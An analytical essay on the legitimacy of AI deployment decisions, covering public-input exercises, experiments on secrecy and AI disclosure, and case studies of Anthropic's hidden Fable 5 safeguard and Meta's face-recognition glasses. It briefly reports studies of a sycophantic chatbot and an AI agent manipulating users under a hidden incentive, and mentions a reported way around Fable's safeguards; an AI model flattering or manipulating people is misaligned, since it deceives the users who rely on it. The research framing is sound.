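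The exercise had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, reports that Anthropic added a principle on disability rights drawn from this work. But Abiri, in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), complains that the 79-page constitution Anthropic issued for Claude in January 2026 neither mentions the experiment nor uses its lessons. The experiment may still have influenced the constitution, but someone who took part in 2023 could not trace a vote into the document that now governs Claude. Abiri also points out that the constitution openly states that Anthropic decides, and argues that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects.

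In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. The funded teams recruited the participants, and the questions concerned how AI should behave within the law. OpenAI said at the outset that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. The work led to a team for gathering public input, and in August 2025 the company reported that it had surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and had changed some passages as a result. Those surveyed had more influence than most consultations offer, but over the text of the rules and not the release of any model.

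Meta worked with Stanford University on community forums, in which randomly recruited people discuss a question in small groups and question experts. Its 2023 forum on generative AI brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss the principles that chatbots should follow. No launch depended on the answer. Less than two years later, Meta's Reality Labs was planning to introduce face recognition when opposition would be weakest. The forum had shown that Meta could consult the public on a difficult question, but it gave nobody the right to raise later questions with Meta.

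In all three exercises, people outside the company helped shape a model's behaviour, but the company alone decided which models to release and when. Abiri and other critics conclude that public institutions should hold the power these companies keep. A more modest conclusion is that a developer should not cite an exercise about a chatbot's behaviour as evidence that the public approved a launch.

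### Losing to people you can hear

Political scientists call it losers' consent when people who lose a fair vote accept the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (April 2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues reported a randomised experiment on whether hearing from other participants makes acceptance easier. They recruited 181 people in the United States through an online research platform and asked them to vote on three proposals about work, including a $30 federal minimum wage. Everyone then learned that each decision had gone against them.

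Before voting, about half of the participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and views. Separately, about half could explore a chart that placed other participants by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Clicking on someone played a recording of that person describing their experiences. The researchers assigned both features at random, so some people got both and some got neither.

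People who saw the chart trusted the process more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood the decision better, by 0.77. They were also somewhat more willing to abide by the result (0.34) and more likely to feel their input mattered (0.29), though both effects narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hearing the other side seems to have made losing easier to accept, but support for the policies themselves barely changed.

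The interview made people feel more heard, but it didn't significantly raise their trust in the process, and it weakened the benefit of the chart. Among people who had done the interview, seeing the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants were more invested and so reacted more strongly to losing, which resembles a milder form of the frustration effect. One participant who did the interview but didn't see the chart said that when a vote went the right way, "they must have listened".

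The experiment's design is also a reason for caution. The researchers fixed every result in advance and chose which profiles each person saw so that the crowd appeared to agree with the result. They had a good scientific reason, since they wanted to study people who had lost, but it means the chart increased trust in a decision that nobody's vote could have changed. This is the danger MacCoun describes. A company could use such a tool to help people understand a real disagreement, or to make a settled decision look like the will of the majority.

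The study was small, with fewer than 50 people in each of its four groups, and its findings do not cover winners. The proposals were also ordinary political questions on which people expect to be outvoted. A developer's launch usually involves no vote, so its opponents lose to a company rather than to other citizens. Hearing why some users like the product may not reconcile them to that.

### The difficulties of sharing the decision

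Defenders of corporate discretion can reply that giving the public real influence takes too long. Fulay and colleagues note that face-to-face citizens' assemblies often involve only 100 to 200 people and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A developer that releases several models a year could not hold one for each, and delaying a release can do harm if the new version fixes a safety problem.

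This is a good argument against putting every release to a vote, but a weaker one against contestation. A right to challenge takes time only when somebody uses it. Challenges can come after the launch if the company can reverse the change. If it cannot, a fixed period for objections before the launch would limit the delay. Technology may also reduce the time needed, since Fulay and colleagues' AI system conducted more than 90 interviews in two days, though collecting opinions quickly does not oblige anyone to act on them.

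Organised groups can also dominate an open process. Cohen and Suzor cite Yu-Shan Tseng's research on Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, two online platforms for public participation, where tightly networked citizens learned to exploit the rules and the same people tended to keep their influence. An AI company that opened its launches to challenge would hear from rivals, industry lobbies and campaigners with plenty of time, and perhaps very little from a cleaner whose employer had just started using the company's software to set shifts.

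Cohen and Suzor answer that coordination is a normal part of politics and does the most damage when it is hidden. They would have groups take part openly and qualify by published criteria instead of by invitation. The present arrangement also favors some groups, because companies tend to listen more to those that represent a large share of their revenue. A formal right of challenge could give some influence to people who have no money to withhold, though it would not make influence equal.

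The hardest problem is deciding who should have a say. A company can easily consult its users, but they might vote overwhelmingly for a feature, such as face recognition in glasses, whose harms fall on other people. With a general-purpose model, nobody knows in advance everyone who will be affected, because new uses keep appearing. Anthropic's 1,000 participants all lived in the United States, while people use Claude in dozens of countries.

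A larger poll would not fully solve this, since a majority can overlook a harm that falls mainly on a minority. Contestation suits such cases better because a small group with a good objection only has to persuade a reviewer independent of the company, rather than outvote everyone else. For a product that affects many people who never chose it, that reviewer would probably have to be a regulator or a court, because a company can remove the members or powers of a panel it appoints whenever it finds the panel inconvenient.

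## What experiments show about secrecy, disclosure and exposure

The four positions disagree partly about facts, and experiments can check some of them. One is whether people think less of the same decision when someone makes it in secret. Another is whether a deployer gains by announcing a capability, since the announcement may provoke objections that silence would have avoided.

### One agreement, negotiated openly or in secret

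In 2015 and 2016, large crowds in Europe protested against TTIP, a trade agreement that the European Union and the United States were negotiating mostly out of public view. Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, asked whether the secrecy itself had turned people against it. They had 2,575 people in a representative German panel rate an imaginary agreement between the EU and Australia on a six-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". Half read about a trade agreement and half about an environmental one, and everyone in each half read the same good and bad consequences. The trade agreement, for instance, would probably help the German economy but might increase air pollution.

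The researchers varied only the description of the negotiations, which they assigned at random. Some participants read that the negotiators had put every proposal online immediately. Others read that the public had no access and that the results went online only after the negotiations had finished. The rest read nothing about how the negotiations had gone. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant rated the agreement positively.

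| Agreement | No information about the negotiations | Open negotiations | Secret negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 76% | 76% | 57% |
| Trade | 44% | 56% | 36% |

Secrecy lowered support for each agreement by about 20 percentage points compared with openness. Juhl and Hilpert's main figure is lower because it compares the secret version with a mixture of the open version and the version that did not mention the negotiations. They give it as almost 16 percent, but it is a difference of 15.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 19.8).

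This is the clearest evidence against the view that people react only to results. But the same table also gives the sceptics some support. Among people who read nothing about the negotiations, the environmental agreement was 32 points more popular than the trade agreement, a bigger gap than secrecy produced. An environmental agreement negotiated in secret was also about as popular as a trade agreement negotiated openly. A popular capability might therefore keep its majority support after people discover that it was deployed quietly, while a divisive one could lose it.

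People who read nothing about the procedure of the environmental negotiations rated the agreement as highly as those who knew the negotiations had been open, so they did not treat silence about the procedure as secrecy. Juhl and Hilpert think the agreement was already so popular that openness could hardly improve its rating. People may also assume that a procedure was fine when they like the outcome.

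Juhl and Hilpert suggest that people expect less from a secret agreement because members of parliament and journalists could not spot bad clauses and object in time. If so, people partly treat secrecy as evidence that the result is bad. The researchers could not test this directly, but they checked whether people who stood to gain objected less to secrecy. People who said they benefited from globalisation marked the secret agreement down by 0.36 points on the six-point scale, compared with 0.44 for everyone else. People with a university education or skilled qualification, who also tend to gain from trade, marked it down by 0.58, about twice as much as people with neither.

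The experiment differs from a quiet AI deployment in ways that could make reactions to the deployment either milder or stronger. Participants learned of the secrecy from the researchers, who gave no reason for it. A good reason might have softened the reaction, and real negotiators often have one. For example, Juhl and Hilpert cite a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, whose members voiced less dissent after a change that made their discussions more public. On the other hand, the imaginary negotiators published the agreement once they had finished, whereas a quiet deployer also hides the decision. The researchers also asked participants to rate the agreement, but not whether the negotiators had the right to make it.

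### Giving reasons afterwards

A deployer might avoid much of this loss by deciding in private and then explaining the decision. The political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and her colleagues at the University of Gothenburg have tested this in several experiments. They compare transparency in rationale, where the public learns only the reasons for a decision, with transparency in process, where people can also see the discussions, live or later. De Fine Licht and Naurin take this distinction from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (2010). The Swedish parliament mostly offers transparency in rationale, since parties usually settle the votes in closed negotiations and then give their reasons in an open debate. For an AI release, a company would offer transparency in rationale by publishing a document explaining why it thought the model safe, and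 transparency in process by publishing the minutes of the meeting where executives approved the release.

In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, the Gothenburg researchers used imaginary decisions at a school. People were significantly more willing to accept how a decision had been reached when they were given careful reasons for it after a closed meeting. Opening the meeting increased acceptance further only when the people in it argued respectfully and rationally. *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, by Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, describes a version of the experiment about new rules of conduct, in which explaining the rules raised acceptance but showing the discussions did not.

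This favours a developer that deliberates in private and then publishes its reasons, and it supports defenders of confidentiality more than advocates of open meetings. It doesn't help a deployer that says nothing, because publishing the reasons for a decision reveals that the decision was made.

The effect of openness also depends on the subject of the decision. Business of Government (2014) describes an experiment in which de Fine Licht presented 1,032 people with a decision about either closing a library to fund a non-profit organisation or building pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers. People who could follow the whole process accepted the library decision even if they disagreed with it. For the traffic decision, following the whole process made people more willing to protest, while receiving only the reasons afterwards made them less willing. De Fine Licht explains this by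 "taboo tradeoffs", choices that set money against human life or health. Watching governments make such choices may upset people even if they already know it happens.

Decisions to release powerful AI models can involve the same kind of trade-off. A recording of executives weighing a small chance of helping a terrorist against a quarter's revenue would probably anger people more than a written justification, even if the executives had been careful. This is a practical argument for giving reasons while keeping the meeting private, but not necessarily a good moral one. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that a loss of perceived legitimacy can be valuable when openness reveals corruption or other misconduct. If the public would be right to object to the way a company discusses deaths, hiding the discussion only protects the company's reputation.

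The five experiments in de Fine Licht's doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, found that justifications could work as well as more demanding kinds of openness, or even better, and that openness could reduce legitimacy when a decision concerned life and death. Other researchers have found smaller and less consistent effects. In an experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues with 1,546 Dutch adults, a control group read only a general description of one of three regulators. The other participants read how the regulator had first given an offender a second chance and later imposed a sanction, and some of them also read its reasons, its procedure or both. Information about the decision raised trust in the education and health regulators but not significantly in the financial one. Giving reasons raised trust more than other kinds of information only for the education regulator. The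 differences in information accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust.

The financial regulator may be the best comparison for an AI developer. Only 28% of participants said they had a reasonable idea of what it did, about half the share for the other two. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suspect that information is less effective at bringing people closer to an organisation whose work is abstract and technical. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (2020) also concludes, from two survey experiments, that the popular belief that transparency benefits trust needs more critical examination.

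### The appearance of openness

One of de Fine Licht's experiments, reported in *Transparency actually*, helps to explain why actual openness often has so little effect. Among its 1,099 participants, those who thought a decision had been transparent also thought it fairer and were more willing to accept it. But whether they thought it transparent depended mostly on cues, such as statements from outside sources, and much less on how open the decision-makers had been. Actual openness had no direct effect on acceptance.

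For an AI company, this means a journalist who calls a launch secretive may affect public opinion more than 300 pages of documentation. It also gives deployers a reason to seek the appearance of openness. De Fine Licht and Naurin warn that decision-makers who control what they publish can make their behaviour look better than it is, or move the real discussion elsewhere. After television cameras came into EU ministers' meetings, the ministers began holding much longer private lunches beforehand, and the European commissioner Margot Wallström remarked that "we are gaining weight". In Sweden, where the public has broad rights to read official documents, critics say officials have learned to talk instead of writing things down.

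An honest company therefore cannot rely on openness alone to win people over. It also needs someone people trust to confirm that it was open, and an independent evaluator or a critical newspaper would be more credible than its own press office. If that outsider is wrong or depends on the company, people may accept a secretive launch as an open one.

### What it costs to admit using AI

The experiments so far concerned ordinary public decisions. AI may be different, because disclosing its use can lower people's opinion of whoever used it. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every one, participants trusted people or organisations less if they disclosed that they had used AI. These included professors, managers, analysts, designers and investment funds.

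Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. More than 5,000 people took part in total. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had checked the output, did not remove the loss of trust. It also did not matter whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, so a law requiring everyone to disclose might not protect honest users. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

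*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) examines why disclosing AI use can lower trust. The researchers asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Half of the participants learned that the director had written the letter with ChatGPT. They trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less than the other participants did, and saw him as less typical in how he worked, less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann argue that people first notice something unusual and then question whether the person cares about the job and means what he says. The experiment cannot confirm that order, because the researchers measured these perceptions without varying them separately.

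If AI use arouses suspicion because it is unusual, the penalty should shrink as it becomes normal, which Schilke and Reimann expect. Research on people's preferences also shows why someone might be tempted to hide it. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment by Parshakov and colleagues in which participants preferred AI-written answers when they did not know the source, but the preference fell when they did. Hiding the source can therefore win approval for good work that people would otherwise rate lower.

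### What it costs to be found out

*The transparency dilemma* also found that trust fell more when a third party revealed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* reports that trust fell most when people used AI quietly and others later found out. Neither that account nor Ober's gives a figure for the extra loss. People trusted someone most if they never learned about the AI, less if the person disclosed it, and least if somebody else exposed it.

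Choi and Zo (2026), in *How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychological Mechanisms and User Responses*, found a similar pattern in a preliminary experiment with 60 participants. Participants lost more trust and felt more betrayed when other people disclosed the use of AI than when the system disclosed it itself. The sample is too small to say how much more trust they lost, but betrayal is a plausible reason for the difference, because someone who is found out has hidden something people may dislike as well as done it.

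De Fine Licht and Naurin's earlier distinction suggests another reason. When decision-makers publish information themselves, they can choose the moment and prepare an explanation. When a whistleblower or reporter publishes it, they have no time to prepare, and the information is less likely to be flattering. De Fine Licht and Naurin expected that allowing outsiders to publish could make people think better of an institution, but would do less for the individuals exposed. A company with strong protection for whistleblowers might therefore gain some credit from an exposure that ruins the executive responsible.

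People may not believe a disclosure. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants spent their own money to punish people for using language models, and punished heavier use more. They punished people who reported low use more harshly than people whose low use they could observe. A company that says it has made only limited use of a capability may face the same doubt. It would then need someone outside the company to check, as Anthropic allowed METR to do in part.

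### From a colleague's email to a model release

These experiments are an imperfect stand-in for deploying an AI model, mainly because the penalty arises when people thought a human was doing the work. A student who learns that software graded an essay may feel cheated of the professor's attention. ChatGPT's users already know that a model writes the replies, so news that OpenAI has updated it cannot disappoint them in that way. A company may even advertise a new capability, while a professor would be unlikely to advertise grading with AI.

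Participants also judged strangers they had just read about, and Schilke and Reimann leave open whether the results carry over to established relationships, such as a developer's with its regular users. The experiments measured trust, while the dispute about deployment is over who has the right to decide. They covered only how using AI affects a person's reputation, whereas a released model can harm people who never deal with the company. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), the evidence comes from American, Dutch and British samples, and disclosure had both positive and negative effects in advertising.

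The difference between disclosure and exposure probably generalizes better than the penalty for using AI, because it requires only that people object when someone hides something that concerns them, not that they expect human effort. In the German experiment, which did not involve AI, people also disliked an agreement more when they learned that negotiators had kept it from the public.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested disclosures closer to those a developer would have to make. The experiment gave 2,610 people advice from a flattering chatbot. Some saw a label saying only that it was AI, which had no measurable effect. Others saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, in some cases with a description of the effects. These warnings lowered trust in the system by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely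 to say they would return, but had little effect on how much they followed its advice.

This suggests that a developer loses much less trust by admitting a known flaw than a manager does by admitting AI use, at least when users can live with the flaw. OpenAI might have lost little trust if it had announced that its April 2025 update could flatter people. The same result is bad for users, because a warning that doesn't change what they do gives them little protection.

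Giving a good reason can reduce the loss of trust further. Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, showed 1,171 people news images made with AI. All of them lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, whatever the organisation said about them. But people reacted better when it said it had used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave only a disclaimer. The experiment extends the Gothenburg finding about reasons to AI and shows that the kind of reason matters. This gives developers that launch for commercial reasons an incentive to claim other ones.

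Evidence from a real market agrees with the workplace experiments, though it cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the product. Since January 2024, the online games store Steam has required developers to disclose generative AI. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) compared 508,192 reviews of games with that label and games that generate their worlds by older automatic methods. Players recommended the labelled games less often, and many of those who mentioned AI took it as a sign that the developer had made little effort. The labelled games were also cheaper on average, and more reviewers had played them in unfinished form, so some may have been worse games. Bazzaz and Cooper note that players also used "procedural generation" as an insult after the disappointing launch of *No Man's Sky* in 2016, and that years of improvements to the game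 helped change their minds.

Experiments on governments' use of AI mostly vary the system's features, and seldom whether anyone knew about it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) asked people about tax, welfare and bail decisions made either by a human or by an AI, which was described in four different ways. All five versions concern who decides and how, so they can't show the effects of concealment. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, of which only about one in eight was a survey experiment.

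### An illustrative sum

Because companies deploy repeatedly, the expected loss of public acceptance from keeping quiet also depends on how much exposing one deployment damages acceptance of a company's others. As an invented example, suppose a company makes ten deployment decisions. Disclosing a deployment lowers public acceptance by 1 unit, and having a quiet one exposed lowers it by 2. Each quiet deployment has a 10% chance of exposure, independent of the others.

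If the company discloses everything, it loses 10 × 1 = 10 units. If it discloses nothing, and each exposure harms only the deployment exposed, it expects to lose 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units, a fifth as much.

Now suppose that exposing one deployment makes people think less of all ten, because they conclude that the company hides things. The chance that none of the ten is exposed is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so the chance of at least one exposure is about 0.65. An exposure would lose the company 2 units on each of the ten, or 20 in all, so its expected loss is 0.65 × 20, or about 13 units. The company can now expect to lose less by being open, although each deployment's chance of exposure and the loss per deployment have not changed.

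| Chance of exposure for each decision | Openness | Quiet, exposure harms one deployment | Quiet, one exposure taints all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 10 | 1 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 13.0 |
| 20% | 10 | 4 | 17.9 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 20.0 |

Without spillover, quiet deployment has a smaller expected loss than disclosure until the chance of exposure reaches 50%. With full spillover, that threshold falls to about 6.7%. A company that makes 50 quiet deployments under full spillover needs to keep the chance of exposure for each one below about 1.4%, which would be hard for a company with thousands of employees and close press coverage.

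Real spillover is probably partial. If exposure of one deployment causes each of the other nine a fraction *s* of the loss it causes the exposed one, the expected loss at a 10% chance of exposure is about 2 + 11*s*. Quiet deployment then has a larger expected loss than openness only if *s* is above roughly 0.73, which would require people to hold a hidden deployment against nearly everything else the company does.

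*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives some evidence that spillover happens. Participants took advice from an AI agent with a hidden incentive. One group had an interface that exposed the agent's manipulative tactics, and the researchers told everyone about the incentive afterwards. By then, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups. No group used an honest agent for comparison, so some of the drop may have come from simply taking part. The study also measured trust in AI as a whole, so the effect on a company's other products might be larger or smaller.

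If the damage from exposure spreads across the industry, it also hurts rivals, including those that were open. A company that considers only its own losses would then be too willing to keep quiet, and an honest company would benefit less from its honesty.

One result from the same study somewhat favors quiet deployment. People who saw the tactics exposed during the conversation rated the advice lower than those who found out only at the end, even after both groups knew about the hidden incentive. Late discovery did not fully undo the good impression the agent had already made. Users who have relied on a product for a year may likewise be slower to turn against it than people who hear of the problem on the first day.

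The loss from disclosure could also be far from 1. It was close to zero for a bare AI label on a chatbot, and in the German experiment openness made the trade agreement more popular than saying nothing about the negotiations. If the loss were 0.2 units, openness would lose 2 in total, the same as quiet deployment without spillover. For a capability that many people think should not exist, the loss could be much more than 1, so the company would have the most reason to hide the capabilities that the public would most want to know about.

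So this calculation cannot show whether the company was entitled to deploy. Suppose the company makes its staff sign stricter confidentiality agreements, and the chance of exposure falls from 10% to 2%. Under full spillover, the expected loss from keeping quiet falls from 13 units to 3.7, well below the loss from being open. The people affected know no more than before and have no more say. If Williams is right that anyone with power over others owes them a justification, the company owes these people the same justification as before.

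## What happened when AI developers deployed quietly or openly

Researchers can test how people react to secrecy by showing two groups the same decision and telling only one group that it was secret. Companies rarely create a comparison like that, but Anthropic came close in June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 with several restrictions on what the model would help with. It told users whenever a restriction took effect, except for one restriction. The reaction is probably the best evidence from a real launch about whether people mind concealment itself or only what a company conceals.

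### One model, two kinds of restriction

Fable 5 is the publicly available version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but their safeguards differ. Fable's include classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch post of 9 June, described classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. If a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time. The company acknowledged that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. They took effect in under 5% of sessions.

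Anthropic left out of the post another restriction, on requests for help with developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. The company described it only in the system card, on page 13 according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted the original passage, which said this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would answer the request itself rather than hand it to another model, but it would answer less well because Anthropic would alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it worked, or retrain a small part of it. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

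Someone whose request set off the cybersecurity classifier would know it, and could rephrase, complain or try a rival's model. Someone caught by the hidden safeguard had no reason to do any of this, because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary bad one. The safeguard could therefore also bother people whose answers it had not weakened, since anyone who worked on AI and got a poor answer from Fable had reason to wonder whether it was poor on purpose.

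Anthropic gave a safety reason for the restriction. In its *System Card* (2026), the company said it might speed up other developers, who could then build equally risky models without equal safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it wanted a technical barrier against the people most willing to break that rule. But the passage Willison quoted gives no reason for hiding the restriction.

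### The backlash and the apology

The outcry began within hours of the launch, as outside readers such as Jonathon Ready, whose post Willison shared, drew attention to the passage. Critics' objections differed. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open AI models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible filters could frustrate users but that Anthropic had the right to impose them and was consistent in doing so. He could not accept a model that became less capable without notice, and he asked why Anthropic had not built a visible classifier for AI research too.

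Others would have objected to the restriction in any form. Goldman quotes Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complaining that Anthropic would use its own best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. His objection is about neutrality, so an on-screen notice would not answer it. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, seems to have mocked the visible biology filters and the hidden safeguard in the same post, and argued that concentrating these capabilities slows down science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, combined the two complaints, calling the policy "secret sabotage" and saying it strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse to behave like monopolists.

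Some critics also feared that academics would be unable to benchmark the model, according to Understanding AI. If an outside team had tested how well Fable could help build frontier models, it might have unknowingly measured the weakened version and published a figure that made the model look safer than it was. Concealment of this kind harms the people whose job is to check a developer's claims, as well as customers.

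Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Its explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was mostly about speed. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn how to get round it, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly while blocking few harmless requests by mistake.

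Unlike the timing in Meta's memo, this reason did not depend on avoiding critics. But it was a reason to hide the safeguard only if Anthropic had to launch on 9 June. The company could have waited until it had a robust visible filter, but it hid the safeguard to launch sooner. The earlier launch benefited customers who wanted the model and also Anthropic, which earlier that month had filed confidentially to go public.

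The new arrangement kept the restriction, but Opus 4.8 would now answer flagged requests about AI development, and users would see a notice every time. Programmers using Claude through its API, the interface for other software, would get a refusal with a reason. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company defended the remaining limit partly on national security grounds, since it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. A spokesperson also told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while Anthropic refined its classifiers. AI researchers therefore went from a narrow filter they could not see to a visible one that might block more of their harmless requests.

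Some coverage confuses the two versions. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the original safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, which is how the replacement works and how the cybersecurity filters had worked from the start. This makes the original look milder than it was, because switching models is a refusal to give the best available answer, whereas under the hidden safeguard users received a weakened answer presented as the best one.

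Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and noted the revision in a changelog, but the original passage is no longer in the document, so readers who want to see it have to rely on people who copied it, such as Willison and Lambert. The revised card still describes how Anthropic gave its Claude models internal documents about the hidden safeguard before the launch and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 expressed several concerns, and Anthropic reports that it had resolved the central ones by the launch. Its account does not mention similar interviews with the researchers whose work the safeguard would affect. When Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible one, Mythos 5 preferred the new version but still expressed some concerns.

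### How close this comes to an experiment

Anthropic released both kinds of restriction on the same day, in the same model, and described them in the same document. If people reacted only to how much a restriction got in their way, the visible filters should have caused the bigger outcry. They took effect in up to 5% of sessions, while the hidden safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic. The units differ, but the gap is large enough that this hardly matters. The visible filters were also clumsy. For example, Understanding AI describes asking Fable "What is protein?" and being switched to Opus 4.8. People found this irritating, but the hidden safeguard was the one that Lambert called appalling and Anthropic apologised for.

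This supports the view that concealment itself reduces legitimacy, but the restrictions also differed in other ways, which makes the comparison unreliable. The hidden safeguard affected AI researchers, who read system cards and have large audiences online, so they were better placed than most people to start an argument about an AI model. A biologist with an equally good complaint about the visible filters was less likely to be heard.

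The motives also looked different. Anthropic gains little commercially by refusing to help hackers, but it does gain when its rivals work more slowly. Many critics would have suspected the company of protecting its lead even if it had announced the restriction in the first line of its launch post. The post might have provoked a dispute about competition instead of secrecy, and nobody can say which would have been worse for Anthropic.

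Comparing the days before and after the apology avoids some of these problems, because the secrecy ended while the restriction, the people it affected and the suspected motive stayed roughly the same. Anthropic got some credit for making the safeguard visible. Lambert added a note to his article on 11 June praising the quick change, but wrote that it did "not fully address the trust that has been broken". Willison called the change good news but said Anthropic would do much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Howard's complaint still applied, since Anthropic could go on using its own model as it liked.

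Those reactions suggest that people objected partly to the concealment, and that ending it repaired only part of the damage. But they come from a handful of people over very few days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards, and disputed that the method was serious. By then, customers had had the visible version for two days at most, and some may never have received it. Anthropic later restored access, but the suspension had given users something much bigger to be angry about, so no later change in their opinion of the company can be attributed to the apology.

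The case also shows a perverse incentive. Anthropic published the passage itself and lost trust for being partly honest, although users might never have detected a safeguard that affected so little traffic and left no visible sign. A developer that had written nothing in its system card might have lost no trust. But silence would have been risky, because the developer's own staff would have known and users notice some silent changes. Earlier in 2026, Goldman writes, developers complained in large numbers after Anthropic quietly changed its coding tool, Claude Code, in ways they said had made it worse. The experiments on exposure suggest that Anthropic would probably have lost more trust if outsiders had exposed the Fable safeguard months later.

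### Meta's NameTag

Anthropic disclosed its safeguard where few people would look. Meta said nothing publicly about NameTag, its internal name for face recognition in its Ray-Ban smart glasses, until outsiders had revealed the plan. Outsiders later revealed the code too.

Meta had already shut down Facebook's face recognition system once, in 2021, and deleted more than a billion faceprints after criticism from privacy advocates and regulators, according to Digital Trends. That same year Andrew Bosworth, then head of Meta's hardware division and now its chief technology officer, said the company was looking at the technology for smart glasses, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it*. In the May 2025 memo, Meta planned to launch NameTag while its critics were busy, starting at a conference for blind people, but the conference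 launch did not happen in 2025, according to the New York Times report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses*.

The New York Times published the memo's contents on 13 February 2026. Meta replied that it was still "thinking through the options", according to The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses*, which adds that the memo acknowledged risks to safety and privacy. Three days later, the columnist Dave Lee objected to both the technology and the timing in *Meta Is Wrong to Try to Sneak Into Privacy Intrusion* (2026), complaining that Meta thought people were too distracted for a proper debate.

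Senator Markey's office told Meta in a letter that the planned timing was a sign the company knew the technology was risky. This reasoning fits what Juhl and Hilpert suspected in their experiment on trade agreements, that people treat secrecy as evidence of a bad result. The memo gave Meta's opponents an argument they could not have made from the technology alone, because a company confident in its product would have less reason to time the launch around its critics.

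The letter from the Consumer Federation of America and its 63 co-signatories followed in March. In April more than 70 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, demanded that Meta scrap the feature. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta answered that its competitors offered this kind of product and Meta did not.

By then much of the code was already on people's phones. WIRED's analysis, published on 4 June, found that Meta had added it to the Meta AI app over several updates in 2026, and that core components had been there as early as January. Meta began adding the code about eight months after the memo and at least a couple of weeks before the leak. When the company said in February that it was thinking through the options, and in April that it did not offer such a product, parts of the system were already in an app with more than 50 million downloads.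 Both statements were literally true because the feature was switched off, but readers could not have told from them how far the work had gone.

According to Constantin, the code would use one AI model to find a face in the view of the glasses' camera, another to crop it, and a third to turn it into a biometric signature, a set of numbers that identifies the face. The app would compare the signature with others stored on the phone and alert the wearer if it recognised someone. It would also crop, index and store the faces of people it did not recognise, so that it could process them later. EFF examined the code and confirmed WIRED's findings.

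Meta released a new version of the app on 5 June without the face-recognition code, except for fragments such as a label in an internal menu and a dead link.

Meta objected to the coverage. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, said before publication that he could not explain how the feature would work because it did not exist. He later called it "purely exploratory" and said that the company had made no final decision. Dellinger reports that Stone also complained that WIRED did not say until the fourth paragraph of its article that the feature was not enabled, and that Bosworth called the article "incredibly misleading".

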